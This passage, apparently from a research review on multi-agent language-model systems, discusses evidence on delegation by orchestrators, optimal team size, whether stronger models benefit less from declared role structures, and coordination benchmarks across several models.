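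An orchestrator can also harm the work if it doesn't know enough to delegate well. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found that delegating searches to other agents brought no consistent gain in accuracy. Delegation could substantially lower accuracy on questions about events after the orchestrating model's training data ended. The same model did much better when it used the search tool itself. One recurring problem was that the orchestrator's request distorted the original question.

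The best team size may depend on the design as well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents when building web applications. Beyond that, coordination overhead grew faster than the savings. Cursor ran hundreds of workers at once, but they didn't communicate with one another, and Lin doesn't report a comparable efficiency measure.

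### Do stronger models need less structure?

The advantage of a team over a single agent is separate from the advantage of a declared structure over an emergent one. The team's advantage probably shrinks on many tasks as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and better models will pass that level on more tasks. The threshold is only a rough guide. On office work, where single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, peers that debate did slightly better than a single agent. The statistical model behind the threshold also explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on data it wasn't fitted to. The newest models in the main experiments were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

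Limited evidence suggests that declared structure helps stronger models less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free roles, while GLM-5 did worse with them. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, the weaker of two models lost more performance when the program stopped enforcing the links. But Mieczkowski and colleagues found that advance assignment worked better for all three models they tested, including Sonnet 4.6.

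Progress in general ability may not bring equal progress in coordination either. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested 13 models in a survival game where agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target at once, or one agent to finish within a short time what another has started. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks, the second-highest share, but only 4.2% of the reward for coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% for ordinary tasks and 17.5% for coordination. Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, also coordinated better than GPT-5.4. These results suggest that a developer can't judge how much structure a model needs from how well it works alone, though the study didn't compare declared and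 emergent structures.

Whether a declared structure helps probably depends on why the team needs it. If the difficulty is deciding what each agent should contribute, a stronger model can make better use of what its teammates have written, and a fixed list of roles may only get in its way. Conflicts over shared files are different because when three agents claim the same function in the same round, none of them can have read the others' claims, however capable the model is. A stronger model may notice the conflict sooner, but by then the team has already done some of the work three times.
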